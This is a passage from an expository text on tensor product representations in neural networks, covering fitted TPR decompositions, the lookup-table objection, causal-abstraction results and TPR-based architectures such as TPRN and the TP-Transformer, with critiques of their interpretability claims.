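This is Fodor and Pylyshyn's list of features again, with "cat-first" and "cat-second" as separate entries. A good fit with such a TPR shows that the network's states are sums with one term for each filler-role pair, but not that the term for "cat" in first position is related to the term for "cat" in second position.

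McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models work this way, partly because the table would be so large. That objection is weaker for small networks. In their experiments with lists of up to six letters, the most successful role scheme has 21 roles, so a full table would have 26 × 21 = 546 entries. They fitted their TPRs to 50,000 lists, which is plenty to estimate 546 vectors. Such a table would also do well on new lists if their letters had already appeared in the same roles.

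Sharing becomes testable when the filler vectors have fewer dimensions than there are fillers. Add a third word, "bird", to the running example, and keep fillers of two numbers each. The vector for "bird" must then be a weighted sum of "cat" and "dog", say cat + dog. Its contribution in first position is then (1, 1, 3, 3) + (3, 3, 4, 4) = (4, 4, 7, 7). The same weights must apply in second position, which gives (1, 2, 4, 6) + (3, 6, 7, 8) = (4, 8, 11, 14). Someone who had seen "bird" only as a first word could therefore work out the weights and predict its contribution as a second word, which a lookup table would not allow.

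### What a fixed role scheme rules out

McCoy and colleagues reply to the charge of relabelling that a TPR can fail. Once a researcher has chosen the role scheme, they point out, the equation can describe only a narrow class of functions. With left-to-right roles, for instance, the lists QMZ, QS and VS determine the code for VMZ. Write Q1 for the contribution of Q in first position, M2 for M in second position and so on. Then

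TPR(QMZ) = Q1 + M2 + Z3 + b

TPR(QS) = Q1 + S2 + b

TPR(VS) = V1 + S2 + b

Subtracting the second line from the first and adding the third cancels Q1 and S2 and leaves one b:

TPR(QMZ) − TPR(QS) + TPR(VS) = V1 + M2 + Z3 + b = TPR(VMZ)

No choice of filler vectors, role vectors, W or b can avoid this. A network could in principle give each of the about 309 million lists of six letters an unrelated vector, but a left-to-right TPR has to build all of those vectors from 26 × 6 = 156 contributions and a constant.

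The equation also distinguishes between role schemes. If a network numbers positions from the right, Q is third from the end in QMZ but second from the end in QS, so the two Q terms no longer cancel. Such a network would instead satisfy QMZ − SZ + SV = QMV. These predictions can be wrong. For example, left-to-right roles gave a poor approximation of networks that McCoy and colleagues had trained to reverse lists. They also tried defining a letter's role by its two neighbours. This scheme has 729 roles and many more adjustable numbers than the 21-role scheme, but it did worse on every task in which order mattered.

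This reply answers the charge that a TPR can fit anything, but not the lookup-table objection. The derivation never uses the assumption that Q1 and Q2 share a filler, so a table of 156 unrelated vectors satisfies the equation just as well.

How much a TPR rules out also depends on its role scheme. The 21 roles that worked best combine a letter's position from the left with its position from the right, which together fix the length of the list, so a three-letter list and a two-letter list have no roles in common. If the role vectors are independent, the TPR amounts to six separate tables, one for each length, and implies no equation like the one that links QMZ to QS. It still constrains lists of the same length by requiring, for example, that QMZ − QSX + VSX equal VMZ.

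A researcher could go further and use roles such as "first letter of the list QMZ". Every list would then have its own roles, and the TPR would fit any set of hidden states perfectly. Fodor and Pylyshyn's features for whole situations, such as being the one who loves Mary, are less extreme examples of such specific roles. So a TPR is informative only to the extent that the researcher fixes a limited set of roles before looking at the fit.

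### Unrestricted maps

A theorem about causal abstraction, a related method, shows what happens without such limits. Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and uses a reversible function, the alignment map, to turn each hidden state into a new set of variables, one of which is supposed to correspond to a variable in the algorithm. The researcher copies that variable's value from one run to the other, reverses the map and lets the network finish. The test counts as a success if the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap.

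*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect one exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable. Different inputs must produce different hidden states at every layer. At each layer, every possible output must be reachable from some hidden state. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task.

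Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than their theorem by including networks that could not solve the task. In one experiment, they tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on a text that introduces Juana and Kristi and breaks off after "Kristi gave it to", where the model should continue with "Juana". Using a flexible nonlinear map, they matched an algorithm for this task to untrained models with random weights, and the swaps succeeded 100% of the time. Linear maps came close to that rate only in a fully trained model, and their success rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

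The W of a fitted TPR is linear, so it is less powerful than these nonlinear maps, and the theorem does not apply to it. The freedom in a TPR lies mainly in the choice of roles. But linearity isn't a complete safeguard. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. They also found that a map trained on one set of names failed on texts with different names, so their perfect scores came from maps that worked only for names seen in training.

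### Observations that would tell a decomposition from a relabelling

Two objections remain, and they require different evidence. Fodor and McLaughlin object that the filler-role pairs do nothing in the network. The lookup-table objection is that the pairs may be real but have no shared parts.

| Observation | Would a lookup table of pairs also produce it? | Evidence that the network uses the pairs? |
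|---|---|---|
| Good numerical fit on new lists of familiar pairs | Yes | No |
| QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ holds among the network's own states | Yes | No |
| Swapping one familiar pair for another changes the output as predicted | Yes | Yes |
| Fillers have the same weights relative to one another in every role | Only by coincidence | No |
| The fitted TPR predicts the state for a pair left out of the fitting | Only by coincidence | No |
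| Editing in a pair left out of the fitting changes the output as predicted | Only by coincidence | Yes |

The last row answers both objections. The table omits similarity between filler vectors because A can change it arbitrarily. Researchers who want to know whether separate fits agree should compare the effects of swaps.

Researchers also need to know how well a TPR fits the same network before training. Consider Elman's recurrent network without its nonlinear function, starting from a state of zeros. If U holds the weights for the old state and W_x those for the new word x, the state after three words is

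h_3 = W_x x_3 + U W_x x_2 + U² W_x x_1

This is exactly a sum of filler-role pairs, with positions counted from the right, and it holds even if U and W_x are random. The fillers are also shared, since the same x appears in every role. A real network applies a nonlinear function at each step, so the equation no longer holds exactly, but it can be a close approximation when activities stay in the range where that function is nearly linear. A good fit to a trained recurrent network could therefore come from its architecture, and only a comparison with the untrained network would show how much of the structure it had learned.

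## Networks built with filler-role layers and what their roles came to mean

Between 2017 and 2021, Smolensky, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, and their collaborators built several networks that use tensor products internally. Most of their papers describe these networks as easier to interpret than ordinary ones, although the designers let training determine what the symbols and roles stand for.

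### A symbol and a role for every word

Palangi and colleagues named their question-answering network the Tensor Product Recurrent Network (TPRN). They started from BiDAF, a strong system of the time that answers a question by finding the relevant words in a passage. One of its layers processes the text with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with learned gates much like the GRU's. They replaced that layer with one that builds a TPR for each word, and kept the published settings for the other layers.

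At each word, the new layer receives the word's own vector w_t and its own previous state v_{t−1}. From these it computes 100 weights for the symbols, which is their name for fillers, and 20 weights for the roles:

a_S = σ(W_S w_t + U_S vec(v_{t−1}) + b_S)

a_R = σ(W_R w_t + U_R vec(v_{t−1}) + b_R)

As in Elman's network, σ maps every number into the range from 0 to 1. Each symbol and each role also has a learned vector of ten numbers. The symbol vectors are the columns of a matrix S and the role vectors are the columns of a matrix R. The layer adds up the symbol vectors according to their weights, does the same for the role vectors, and multiplies the two results:

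v_t = (S a_S)(R a_R)ᵀ = S B Rᵀ, where B = a_S a_Rᵀ

B is a table with 100 rows and 20 columns, one cell for each symbol-role pair. The state v_t has only 10 × 10 = 100 numbers, which the network passes to the later layers and uses when it processes the next word. A second copy of the layer reads the text backwards.

The penalty in the training objective that favours choosing one symbol and one role applies to both sets of weights:

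Q(a) = Σ_i a_i²(1 − a_i)² + (Σ_i a_i² − 1)²

The first part of the penalty is zero only when every weight is 0 or 1, and the second only when the squares of the weights add up to 1. Both are zero only when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. For two symbols, the penalty is 0 for the weights (1, 0), 0.375 for (0.5, 0.5) and 1 for (1, 1). Palangi and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 0.00001 and found that the results did not depend much on this number. The penalty applies only during training, so the trained network can still blend several symbols or roles.

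The state v_t holds roughly one symbol-role pair, rather than a sum over the words of the sentence. Earlier words affect it only by influencing which symbol and role the current word gets. Tang, Smolensky and de Sa (2018), in *A Simple Recurrent Unit with Reduced Tensor Product Representations*, likewise describe the hidden state of TPRN as a single binding. Blending symbols and roles does not allow the state to hold two separate pairs. If the network gives equal weight to the symbols for "cat" and "dog" and to the roles of subject and object, B contains all four pairs equally, and no choice of weights leaves only cat-as-subject and dog-as-object. The network gives each word its own vector, as other recurrent networks do, so it does not need to keep several words apart within one vector, which is the problem Smolensky designed TPRs to solve.

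Reading TPRN doesn't require unbinding either. Palangi and colleagues look directly at a_S and a_R, which form a local code with one unit for each of the 100 symbols and 20 roles. The penalty pushes these units towards being on or off. The state v_t would be harder to read, because neither the 100 symbol vectors nor the 20 role vectors can be linearly independent if each has ten numbers. Any gain in readability could therefore come from the narrow, nearly discrete choice of symbols and roles rather than from the tensor product. A network that made the same two choices but concatenated the two vectors instead of multiplying them would distinguish between these explanations, but Palangi and colleagues don't report one.

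### Two networks behind one claim

Palangi and colleagues wrote that "no performance penalty need be paid for this increased interpretability". They tested this on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions people wrote about Wikipedia articles. Answers are scored by exact match, the percentage that agree completely with a human answer, and by F1, which also gives credit for partial overlap.

| Measure | TPRN | BiDAF |
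|---|---|---|
| Exact match, validation questions | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Exact match, test questions | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| F1, validation questions | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| F1, test questions | 76.3 | 76.8 |

TPRN is about a point ahead on the validation questions and half a point behind on the test questions, so it is fair to call the two systems comparable. But Palangi and colleagues got these scores with a TPRN that had 600 symbols, 100 roles and gates identical to an LSTM's. They interpreted only a smaller TPRN, with 100 symbols and 20 roles, and did not report its score.

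The claim therefore combines the accuracy of one network with the readability of another. The small network may have been just as accurate, or the large one just as readable, but there are reasons to doubt the second. The large network has five times as many roles, so a grammatical category could be split among several of them. LSTM-style gates also let a network carry part of an old state forward, and a state that includes part of an old one is no longer a single filler-role pair. Supporting the claim would require measuring accuracy and readability on the same network.

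### Reading the roles in both directions

Palangi and colleagues expected the symbols to take on word meanings and the roles grammatical ones. To check the roles, they ran the trained network on SQuAD questions, chose a threshold for each role, and listed the words whose weight for that role was above the threshold.

For two roles, Palangi and colleagues report how many of the words with the role fit its proposed meaning, and how many of the words that fit that meaning have the role.

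| Role | Proposed meaning | Words with this role that fit the meaning | Words of this kind that have the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Determiner | 96% | 70% of "a", "an" and "the" |
| 17 | Predicate (verb or adjective) | 82% | 4% of verbs |

"Determiner" is a good but imperfect name for role 9. The role covers 76% of the occurrences of "the" but only 46% of those of "a", and Palangi and colleagues say that other roles may also serve determiners. Role 17 is named "predicate". A word with this role is probably a verb or an adjective, but only one in 25 verbs has it. The role presumably reflects whatever distinguishes those verbs from the others, which the name does not capture.

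This weakens another argument by Palangi and colleagues. They compared TPRN with the Stanford tagger, a program that labels words with parts of speech. In the phrase "to Doctor Who", about the television character, the tagger labelled "Doctor" as a verb in 4 cases out of 5. TPRN gave role 17 a weight near zero in all 5, which they count as avoiding the mistake. But TPRN rarely assigns role 17 to verbs, so the low weight would be unsurprising even if TPRN had treated "Doctor" as one.

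They interpret role 10 as the plural. Every occurrence of "area" had a weight below 0.25 for this role and every occurrence of "areas" a weight above it. The average weight was 0.1 for "he" and for "him", 0.4 for "they" and 0.6 for "them". Role 6 appears to separate subjects from objects. It was strongly active for 111 of 124 occurrences of "he" and all 77 of "they", but for only 1 of 27 occurrences of "him" and none of the 34 of "them". (The thresholds differed, at 0.52 for one pair and 0.18 for the other.)

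These results are tidy, but each compares different words. "He" and "him" enter the network with different word vectors, so a unit could separate them without using anything else in the sentence. Palangi and colleagues chose pronouns because only pronouns in English mark the difference between subject and object. An unmarked noun would be a better test of whether the network tracks grammatical function, since "cats" looks the same in "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

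Their best evidence comes from the phrase "Doctor Who", which is a name in "Doctor Who travels" but works as a common noun in "the first Doctor Who", where it means one of several actors or incarnations. Role 7 is active for the common noun and inactive for the name. Treated as a classifier, it makes 7 mistakes in 185 cases, while the tagger makes 46. The tagger is a weak baseline, since always answering "name" would produce only 18 mistakes, but Role 7 does better than that too. It must be using the context, because the words are identical. Role 1, which marks the opening of a question, as in "how many teams" or "what kind of buildings", also helps separate two uses of the same word. In sentences about Doctor Who, all 30 uses of "who" as a question word had this role, while 81% of the uses of "Who" in the name did not.

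### Symbols and their labels

Palangi and colleagues assigned each of about 121,000 words in the validation set to the symbol it matched most closely, and inspected the best matches. Those for symbol 27 include "printmaker", "composer", "mathematician" and "guitarist", so they read it as "occupation", although "how" and "strict" are also on its list. Symbol 11 covers most forms of "to be", including 93% of the occurrences of "is". Other symbols have no evident theme; for example, the words closest to symbol 2 include "phrase", "wrong", "God" and "nickname".

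The label a symbol gets can depend on whether one starts from the words or from the symbol. Palangi and colleagues call Symbol 29 the "month of the year" symbol because the network assigns it to at least some occurrences of most month names, including all of those of "March" and 71% of those of "April". But only two of the 30 words that match the symbol best are months. Seventeen are years, such as 1862 and 1942, and others include "kilometre", "slavery" and "Rhine", so someone who started from this list would probably not have chosen "month".

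The word "who" received four different symbols, depending partly on its use:

| Use of "who" | Symbol 25 | Symbol 52 | Symbol 97 | Symbol 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main question word | 0 | 1,062 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative pronoun ("the actor who") | 14 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Part of a name | 0 | 27 | 16 | 126 |

Palangi and colleagues interpret symbol 25 as "who" used as a relative pronoun, symbol 52 as "who" used as a question word, and symbol 98 as "who" used as a name. When the symbol for a "who" doesn't match its use, they count it as a mistake by the network. But in the table, more relative pronouns have symbol 98 than symbol 25, so the mistake could just as well be in the label for symbol 98.

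Palangi and colleagues connect a symbol's label to TPRN's behaviour only when they discuss its wrong answers. When asked "What type/genre of TV show is Doctor Who?", TPRN answered "Time Lord", which would be a sensible reply to a question about who the Doctor is. It had given "Who" symbol 52, the one for question words. They report such wrong answers in 44% of cases (4 out of 9) when the name had the wrong symbol and 9% when it had symbol 98. The sample is tiny, and they didn't change the symbol to see whether the answer would change, so a third factor, such as an unusual sentence, could have caused both the wrong symbol and the wrong answer.

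### The missing reading of the LSTM

Palangi and colleagues compared TPRN's accuracy with BiDAF's, but they did not look for grammatical categories in BiDAF's LSTM, which they needed to do to support their claim of increased interpretability. If someone set a threshold for each LSTM unit and listed the words that pushed its activation above that threshold, some units might pick out determiners or plurals just as well. In that case, the tensor product would not have made the categories easier to find.

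They suggest that well-trained language networks will tend to arrive at similar representations of their input, because they all need to capture the same regularities. If so, an LSTM trained on the same questions should make many of the same grammatical distinctions. McCoy and colleagues proposed in the title of their 2018 paper that ordinary recurrent networks implicitly implement TPRs, which would make the LSTM even more similar to the TPR network.

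A fair test would start with the word vectors that enter the layer, since whether a word is a determiner is nearly always clear from the word alone. It would then apply the same search to the LSTM, with the same freedom to choose thresholds and grammatical categories, because comparing 20 roles with all the categories of linguistics gives many chances to find a match. Training TPRN a second time would show whether the determiner role was an accident of the first run. TPRN might well do better than the LSTM, which has no penalty that pushes its units towards being on or off, but the published figures are not enough to tell how large the advantage would be.

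### Captions and the parts of speech

Palangi, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Grammatically-Interpretable Learned Representations in Deep NLP Models*, presented TPRN together with a network that writes captions for images, the Tensor Product Generation Network (TPGN). Huang, Smolensky and colleagues (2017), in *Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling*, describe it in full. It has the form of the unbinding step. One LSTM produces a matrix S_t, a second LSTM produces a vector u_t, and their product determines the next word:

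f_t = S_t u_t

If S_t were a TPR of the caption and u_t were the unbinding vector for "verb", f_t would be the vector for the caption's verb. Training does not force the network to work this way. Huang and colleagues call the design "TPR-capable", meaning that a TPR is one solution it could learn, and they say they will not prove that the learned matrices are TPRs.

TPGN produced somewhat better captions than an LSTM system on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. It scored 0.305 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions in runs of up to four words, while the LSTM system scored 0.292. To interpret TPGN, Huang and colleagues collected the vectors u_t for 1,000 words and found that they could divide the vector space into 17 regions, one for each part of speech. On average, 76% of the words in a region belonged to the same part of speech.

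They also sorted about 1.2 million of these vectors into clusters with an algorithm that was given no information about grammar. With two clusters, nouns, articles and adjectives fell mostly on one side and verbs, prepositions and conjunctions on the other. Apart from the first word of each caption, 97% of nouns and 96% of verbs followed this pattern. With ten clusters, one contained all the first words of captions and another all the second words. The others partly matched grammatical categories. One was 88% nouns and another 91% prepositions, but a third was 37% verbs, 36% prepositions and 20% full stops. The percentages for the ten clusters come from 100 captions that the researchers inspected by hand.

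Huang and colleagues contrast this with "standard LSTMs", which in their view are less interpretable. But the network computes u_t by multiplying the 25-number hidden state of its second LSTM by a matrix and squashing the result, so any grammatical information in u_t is already present in an LSTM's hidden state. An ordinary captioning LSTM also has to predict the next word, and a word largely determines its part of speech, so its states might form similar clusters. Huang and colleagues don't report clustering the states of the LSTM system they outscored. They also don't test whether the same u_t vector retrieves "dog" from one caption's matrix and "train" from another's, which is the property that would make it a role.

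Tang and colleagues built a recurrent unit that goes further in this direction by reducing each filler to a single number. Its new content at each word is

b = Σ_i f_i r_i

where r_i is the vector for role i and f_i is a number. This is the plain sum of directions from the linear representation hypothesis, with roles as the directions and fillers as their strengths. It no longer binds one vector to another, so it cannot represent the same word in two roles by reusing the word's vector. The unit was about as accurate as an LSTM, or slightly better, on tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

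Tang and colleagues looked for roles "dedicated" to a part of speech. They measured how much more often each role and part of speech occurred together than expected by chance, and counted a role as dedicated if it was clearly ahead of the runner-up. Seven of 17 parts of speech had such a role. In another test, which covered only a handful of phrases, the river sense of "bank" in "bank fishing" had the same strongest role as "bank" in "the west bank". They conclude that the unit is easier to interpret than the LSTM and the GRU, but again they did not analyze either of those networks in the same way.

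### A memory that stores a whole story

In the networks above, the hidden state either holds one pair or need not be a TPR at all. Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, built one whose state is a real sum of bindings. It reads short stories and answers questions about them. For "Mary went to the kitchen", it can add

Mary ⊗ is-at ⊗ kitchen

to a three-way array that serves as its memory. If Mary later goes to the garden, the network first multiplies the memory by the vectors for "Mary" and "is-at", which returns "kitchen". It then subtracts the old binding and adds Mary ⊗ is-at ⊗ garden. The question "Where is Mary?" leads to the same multiplication, and the result now points to "garden". Two further operations can move an old fact to a new relation or store a relation in reverse, so that "John is left of Mary" also gives "Mary is right of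 John". All the vectors come from small networks that learn from the questions and answers alone.

Schlag and Schmidhuber trained a single network on all 20 of the artificial reasoning tasks in bAbI. Its average error was 1.3%, against 6.4% for the best earlier system they compared it with. To see what the vectors meant, they took every distinct sentence from one task and grouped the sentences by the similarity of each vector. The vectors for the first entity formed four groups at nearly right angles, one for each person in the stories. The vectors for the first relation formed three less distinct groups, for going somewhere, picking something up and putting it down.

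The vectors for the second entity were less clearly separated by place. They formed two groups for the four places, one for the kitchen and bathroom and the other for the garden and hallway. A researcher who expected one vector per place would have been wrong about this part of the memory, even though the designers had set it aside for entities.

The operations' names also don't reliably describe what they do, so a step called "move" may not perform a move. When Schlag and Schmidhuber removed the other two operations and left only the writing step, the network still solved 12 of the 20 tasks. This surprised them because a person would expect some of these tasks to need more steps. The network had evidently learned representations that made up for the missing operations.

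Schlag and Schmidhuber also tested the network on names that had appeared in only some tasks during training. They added five new names to the stories of eight tasks. One name appeared in training stories for all eight tasks and another for only one, with the rest in between. The network remained accurate on combinations of name and task that were absent from training, and did better than an earlier system. A memory that stored each combination separately would have no basis for answering these correctly. This result is stronger evidence for reusable parts than the clusters are, but it concerns only the network's answers, not whether a person can identify the parts.

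### Roles inside a transformer

In a transformer, each position in the text collects information from other positions through several attention heads, each of which computes a weighted average of those positions' vectors. Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019) argue in *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* that stacking attention layers can obscure which position collected which information.

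Their example is the difference between (a/b)/(c/d) and (a/d)/(c/b). Suppose that position a collects from b and position c collects from d. In a stripped-down transformer, their new states are a + Mb and c + Md, where M is a matrix of learned weights. If a position in the next layer collects equally from both, it receives half of

a + c + Mb + Md

It would receive the same sum if a had collected from d and c from b. In the TP-Transformer of Schlag and colleagues, every head also computes a role vector and multiplies the collected vector by it element by element, written ⊙. The collected parts become V b ⊙ r_a and V d ⊙ r_c, where V is another learned matrix. Swapping b and d now gives a different sum. Schlag and colleagues acknowledge that a full transformer could also avoid the confusion by using additional heads or the nonlinear layers between them.

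Schlag and colleagues used this diagonal of the tensor product because they lacked the computing power to train with the full product. They also note that the diagonal resembles the gates of older networks. A role vector might therefore act as a gate that lets some of a vector's numbers through and blocks others, without standing for a position in a structure.

They tested the design on school and university mathematics problems in 56 categories. "Familiar" problems resemble the training problems, and "harder" ones have, for example, larger numbers or more terms.

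| Network | Weights (millions) | Correct, familiar problems | Correct, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 44.2 | 79.5% | 53.3% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 | 81.9% | 54.7% |
| TP-Transformer, slightly reduced | 43.0 | 80.5% | 52.0% |
| TP-Transformer, much reduced | 30.0 | 79.0% | 54.7% |

At about equal size, the advantage on familiar problems shrinks to one point and the result on harder problems is worse. But a version with about a third fewer weights nearly matches the ordinary transformer on familiar problems and beats it on harder ones. These figures are consistent with a modest benefit from the roles.

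Schlag and colleagues sorted the role vectors of one randomly chosen head on 128 arithmetic problems into 20 clusters. Digits in numerators and digits in denominators fell into different clusters. When one fraction was divided by another, a number in the denominator of the second fraction had a numerator's role, which is correct because dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its inverse. The role thus follows a number's function in the calculation rather than its written position. This is one of the more impressive interpretations of a learned role, but Schlag and colleagues call it an initial result, and they found the pattern by manual inspection.

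They also found that the 64 numbers one head collects from a position were enough to reconstruct nearly the whole 512-number state at that position, in both the TP-Transformer and the ordinary Transformer. The filler therefore carries almost everything the network has computed about a position, probably including its place in the formula. This raises a doubt about whether fillers and roles hold separate kinds of information. Reading only the role vectors would miss any structure the fillers contain.

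### One analysis of two networks

Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) made the kind of comparison that is missing for TPRN. In *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, they applied the same analysis to a trained TP-Transformer and a trained ordinary transformer from the mathematics project.

Russin and colleagues wanted to know whether the networks work out a formula piece by piece. In (x₁ + x₂)/x₃, a network that does so should compute the sum somewhere, plausibly in the vector at the plus sign. If that vector encodes the sum, two problems with sums of 5 and 6 should have more similar vectors there than two with sums of 5 and 12. They therefore measured the correlation between the distance between two vectors and the difference between the two results, using about 200 problems for each of six types of formula.

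| Correlation | TP-Transformer | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, with their own values | 0.440 | 0.436 |
| Digits, with the values of other digits | 0.086 | 0.087 |
| Operators, with their own results | 0.310 | 0.314 |
| Operators, with the results of other operators | 0.122 | 0.167 |

The TP-Transformer and the ordinary transformer both store partial results at the appropriate operators, to nearly the same extent. The TP-Transformer has the higher correlation for nine of the 18 operators in the six formulas. Without the ordinary transformer for comparison, a researcher might have credited this arrangement to the TP-Transformer's roles.

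The TP-Transformer had trained for 1.7 million steps and reached 83% accuracy on the arithmetic part of the collection, while the ordinary transformer had trained for 700,000 steps and reached 61%. Their similarity is more striking given this difference in training. The measurements in the table come from the vectors that heads use to search for information, which both networks have. Russin and colleagues say that other vectors, including the roles, gave similar results. Their test concerns numerical values, so it does not show whether the ordinary transformer also has counterparts to the numerator and denominator roles.

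### Choosing roles from a dictionary

In *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*, Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021) combined the TP-Transformer with TPRN's role dictionary. Each layer has 50 learned role vectors, and every head selects from them by weight. They found that most of these selections were almost one-hot.

Discrete roles helped the network to summarise. On a set of BBC articles, the network with discrete roles scored 35.8 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human one. An ordinary transformer scored 34.5, and a TP-Transformer with unrestricted role vectors scored 32.0. The unrestricted version came last on all four datasets, despite its success in mathematics. The ordinary transformer did slightly better than the discrete version on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, where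 human summaries stay closest to the original wording.

A dictionary of 50 roles sounds easy to inspect, but each word's role vector joins the selections of eight heads. Even if every selection is perfectly one-hot, there are 50⁸, or about 39 trillion, possible combinations per layer. The network also computes the role from the filler:

output = R(F) ⊙ F + F

F is the filler, and R(F) is the role vector the network derives from it, so the same filler vector in the same layer always gets the same role. In Smolensky's scheme, by contrast, a designer can put any filler in any role. The role here therefore looks more like a further property of the filler. The extra F at the end also passes the filler on without any role.

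Jiang and colleagues included an ordinary transformer in their interpretability study. They trained probes to predict four labels for the next word of the summary: its part of speech, its grammatical relation to other words, its role in the event the sentence describes, and whether it belongs to a name. The role vectors carried more information about syntax, while the fillers carried more about meaning, such as whether a word was a person's name. They report that, at every layer, the combined output revealed more about the next word's syntax than the ordinary transformer's states did.

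This is better support for built-in TPRs than the readings of TPRN or TPGN because it has a baseline, though "interpretable" here has a narrow sense. A more accurate probe shows that the information is easier to extract using labelled examples, but not that a person could name the 50 roles in a layer or that the summariser uses the syntax the probe finds.

### From interpretability to reasoning and back

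Later researchers kept building TPRs into networks. *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation* (2024) uses attention to split the input into the parts that a TPR network binds. Shi's doctoral thesis, *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), includes a tensor-product memory network for questions that require several steps of spatial reasoning. The thesis's stated goals are robustness, efficiency and generalisation. Schlag and Schmidhuber had described their memory as a kind of fast weights, which are temporary weights that a network writes while it reads. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) cites their memory as part of that line of research.

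The computing resources that full TPRs need have been an obstacle to building them into networks. Schlag and Schmidhuber point out that training their memory requires storing every intermediate value of a large array for every sentence, which makes it harder to scale up than an LSTM. Most of the other designs simplified the tensor product to save resources, and so lost the guarantee that the state can be separated back into its parts.

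Two papers from 2026 keep interpretability as the goal but do without the special layers. McCoy and colleagues fit TPRs to networks that others have already trained. Zhang and McCoy adopt the hypothesis that neural networks' representations are structured as TPRs even without such layers, and use it to derive and explain other methods of interpretation. If they are right, researchers don't need to redesign a network to interpret it. The hypothesis would also help explain why Russin and colleagues found so little difference between their two transformers.

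## Fitting tensor-product codes to recurrent networks on controlled tasks

Testing whether ordinary networks form TPRs on their own is easier with a task so simple that researchers know what the hidden state must contain. If a network reads a list of digits, compresses it into one vector and then repeats the list from that vector, the vector must encode every digit and its position. Researchers then only need to find out how it encodes them.

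In *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks* (2013), Monner and Reggia trained a recurrent network to interpret sentences in terms of a scene and tested it on new sentences and scenes. They argued that such networks can contain latent symbols that are not visible in the network's structure. McCoy and colleagues (2026) know of no earlier empirical search for filler-role codes that a network had learned by itself, but they say the analysis required detailed reasoning about one architecture, a stripped-down LSTM, and would be hard to repeat on others.

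### Imitating a network's hidden states

In 2018, McCoy and colleagues introduced a method that needs only a network's inputs and hidden states. They called the fitted model a Tensor Product Decomposition Network. Later papers call it DISCOVER or a Tensor Product Encoder.

The researcher first trains the network under study, freezes its weights, and records the encoder's final hidden state for tens of thousands of lists. After choosing a role scheme, the researcher sets the TPR's filler vectors, role vectors, W and b to arbitrary starting values. A standard training algorithm adjusts these values to reduce the squared difference between the TPR's vectors and the recorded states, and stops when the error on a separate set of lists no longer improves. The researcher then measures the substitution accuracy on new lists without further training the TPR or the decoder.

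The TPR is fitted without the decoder or the correct outputs, so it cannot learn the task itself the way some of the alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues apparently did. If the decoder works with the fitted vectors, it does so because they resemble the encoder's.

McCoy and colleagues compared six role schemes. For the digit 4 in the list 5, 2, 4, they assign these roles:

| Role scheme | Role of the digit 4 |
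|---|---|
| Left-to-right | third |
| Right-to-left | last |
| Bidirectional | third from the left and last |
| Neighbours ("Wickelroles") | after 2, before nothing |
| Tree | right branch of the right branch |
| Bag-of-words | in the list |

The trees come from a fixed rule that repeatedly joins the smallest digit, other than the last one, to its right-hand neighbour. Here 2 joins 4 first, and then 5 joins the pair.

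### Copying, reversing, interleaving and sorting digits

The lists in the 2018 experiments had one to six digits. McCoy and colleagues generated 50,000 of them and used 40,000 for training, 5,000 to decide when to stop training, and 5,000 for testing. The encoders and decoders were GRUs with a hidden state of 60 numbers. At each step the decoder used only its previous state, without seeing the digits it had already produced. The researchers trained every network five times from different random starting weights and averaged the results.

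Networks that read and write from left to right learned four tasks, all with accuracies of 99.9% or more. For the input 4, 3, 6, 5, 1, 3, copying returns the same list and reversal returns 3, 1, 5, 6, 3, 4. Interleaving takes digits alternately from the left and right ends, which gives 4, 3, 3, 1, 6, 5. Sorting gives 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6. The table gives the substitution accuracy for each role scheme.

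| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Tree | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Reversal | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Interleaving | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Sorting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

For copying, a single equation with bidirectional roles can replace the whole encoder, with almost no loss of accuracy. The fitted TPR contains no recurrence or nonlinear function, and it was tested on new lists. Left-to-right roles work fairly well, but right-to-left roles work badly. McCoy and colleagues call the network's roles "mildly bidirectional", since it evidently encodes each item's position from the left and, to some extent, its distance from the end.

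On the other tasks, the roles that fit best depend on what the task requires. A reversing network has to produce the last digit first, and right-to-left roles fit it almost perfectly. In interleaving, a digit's place in the output depends on its distance from both ends, and neither left-to-right nor right-to-left roles work. Sorting does not depend on the original order, and the bag-of-words scheme, which fails completely on the other tasks, does nearly as well as any. The sorting networks had largely discarded the order of their input. McCoy and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks learn structured codes only when the task requires them.

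These differences also help show whether a good fit might come from the architecture alone. A recurrent network without its nonlinear function automatically produces a TPR with positions counted from the right. The copying network's code follows positions counted from the left, so training must have moved it away from that default. The copying and reversing networks have the same architecture and differ only in their training. A more direct control would freeze an encoder with random weights, train a decoder to work with it, and fit TPRs to the encoder's states. The 2018 paper includes no such control for the digit networks.

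### The influence of the decoder

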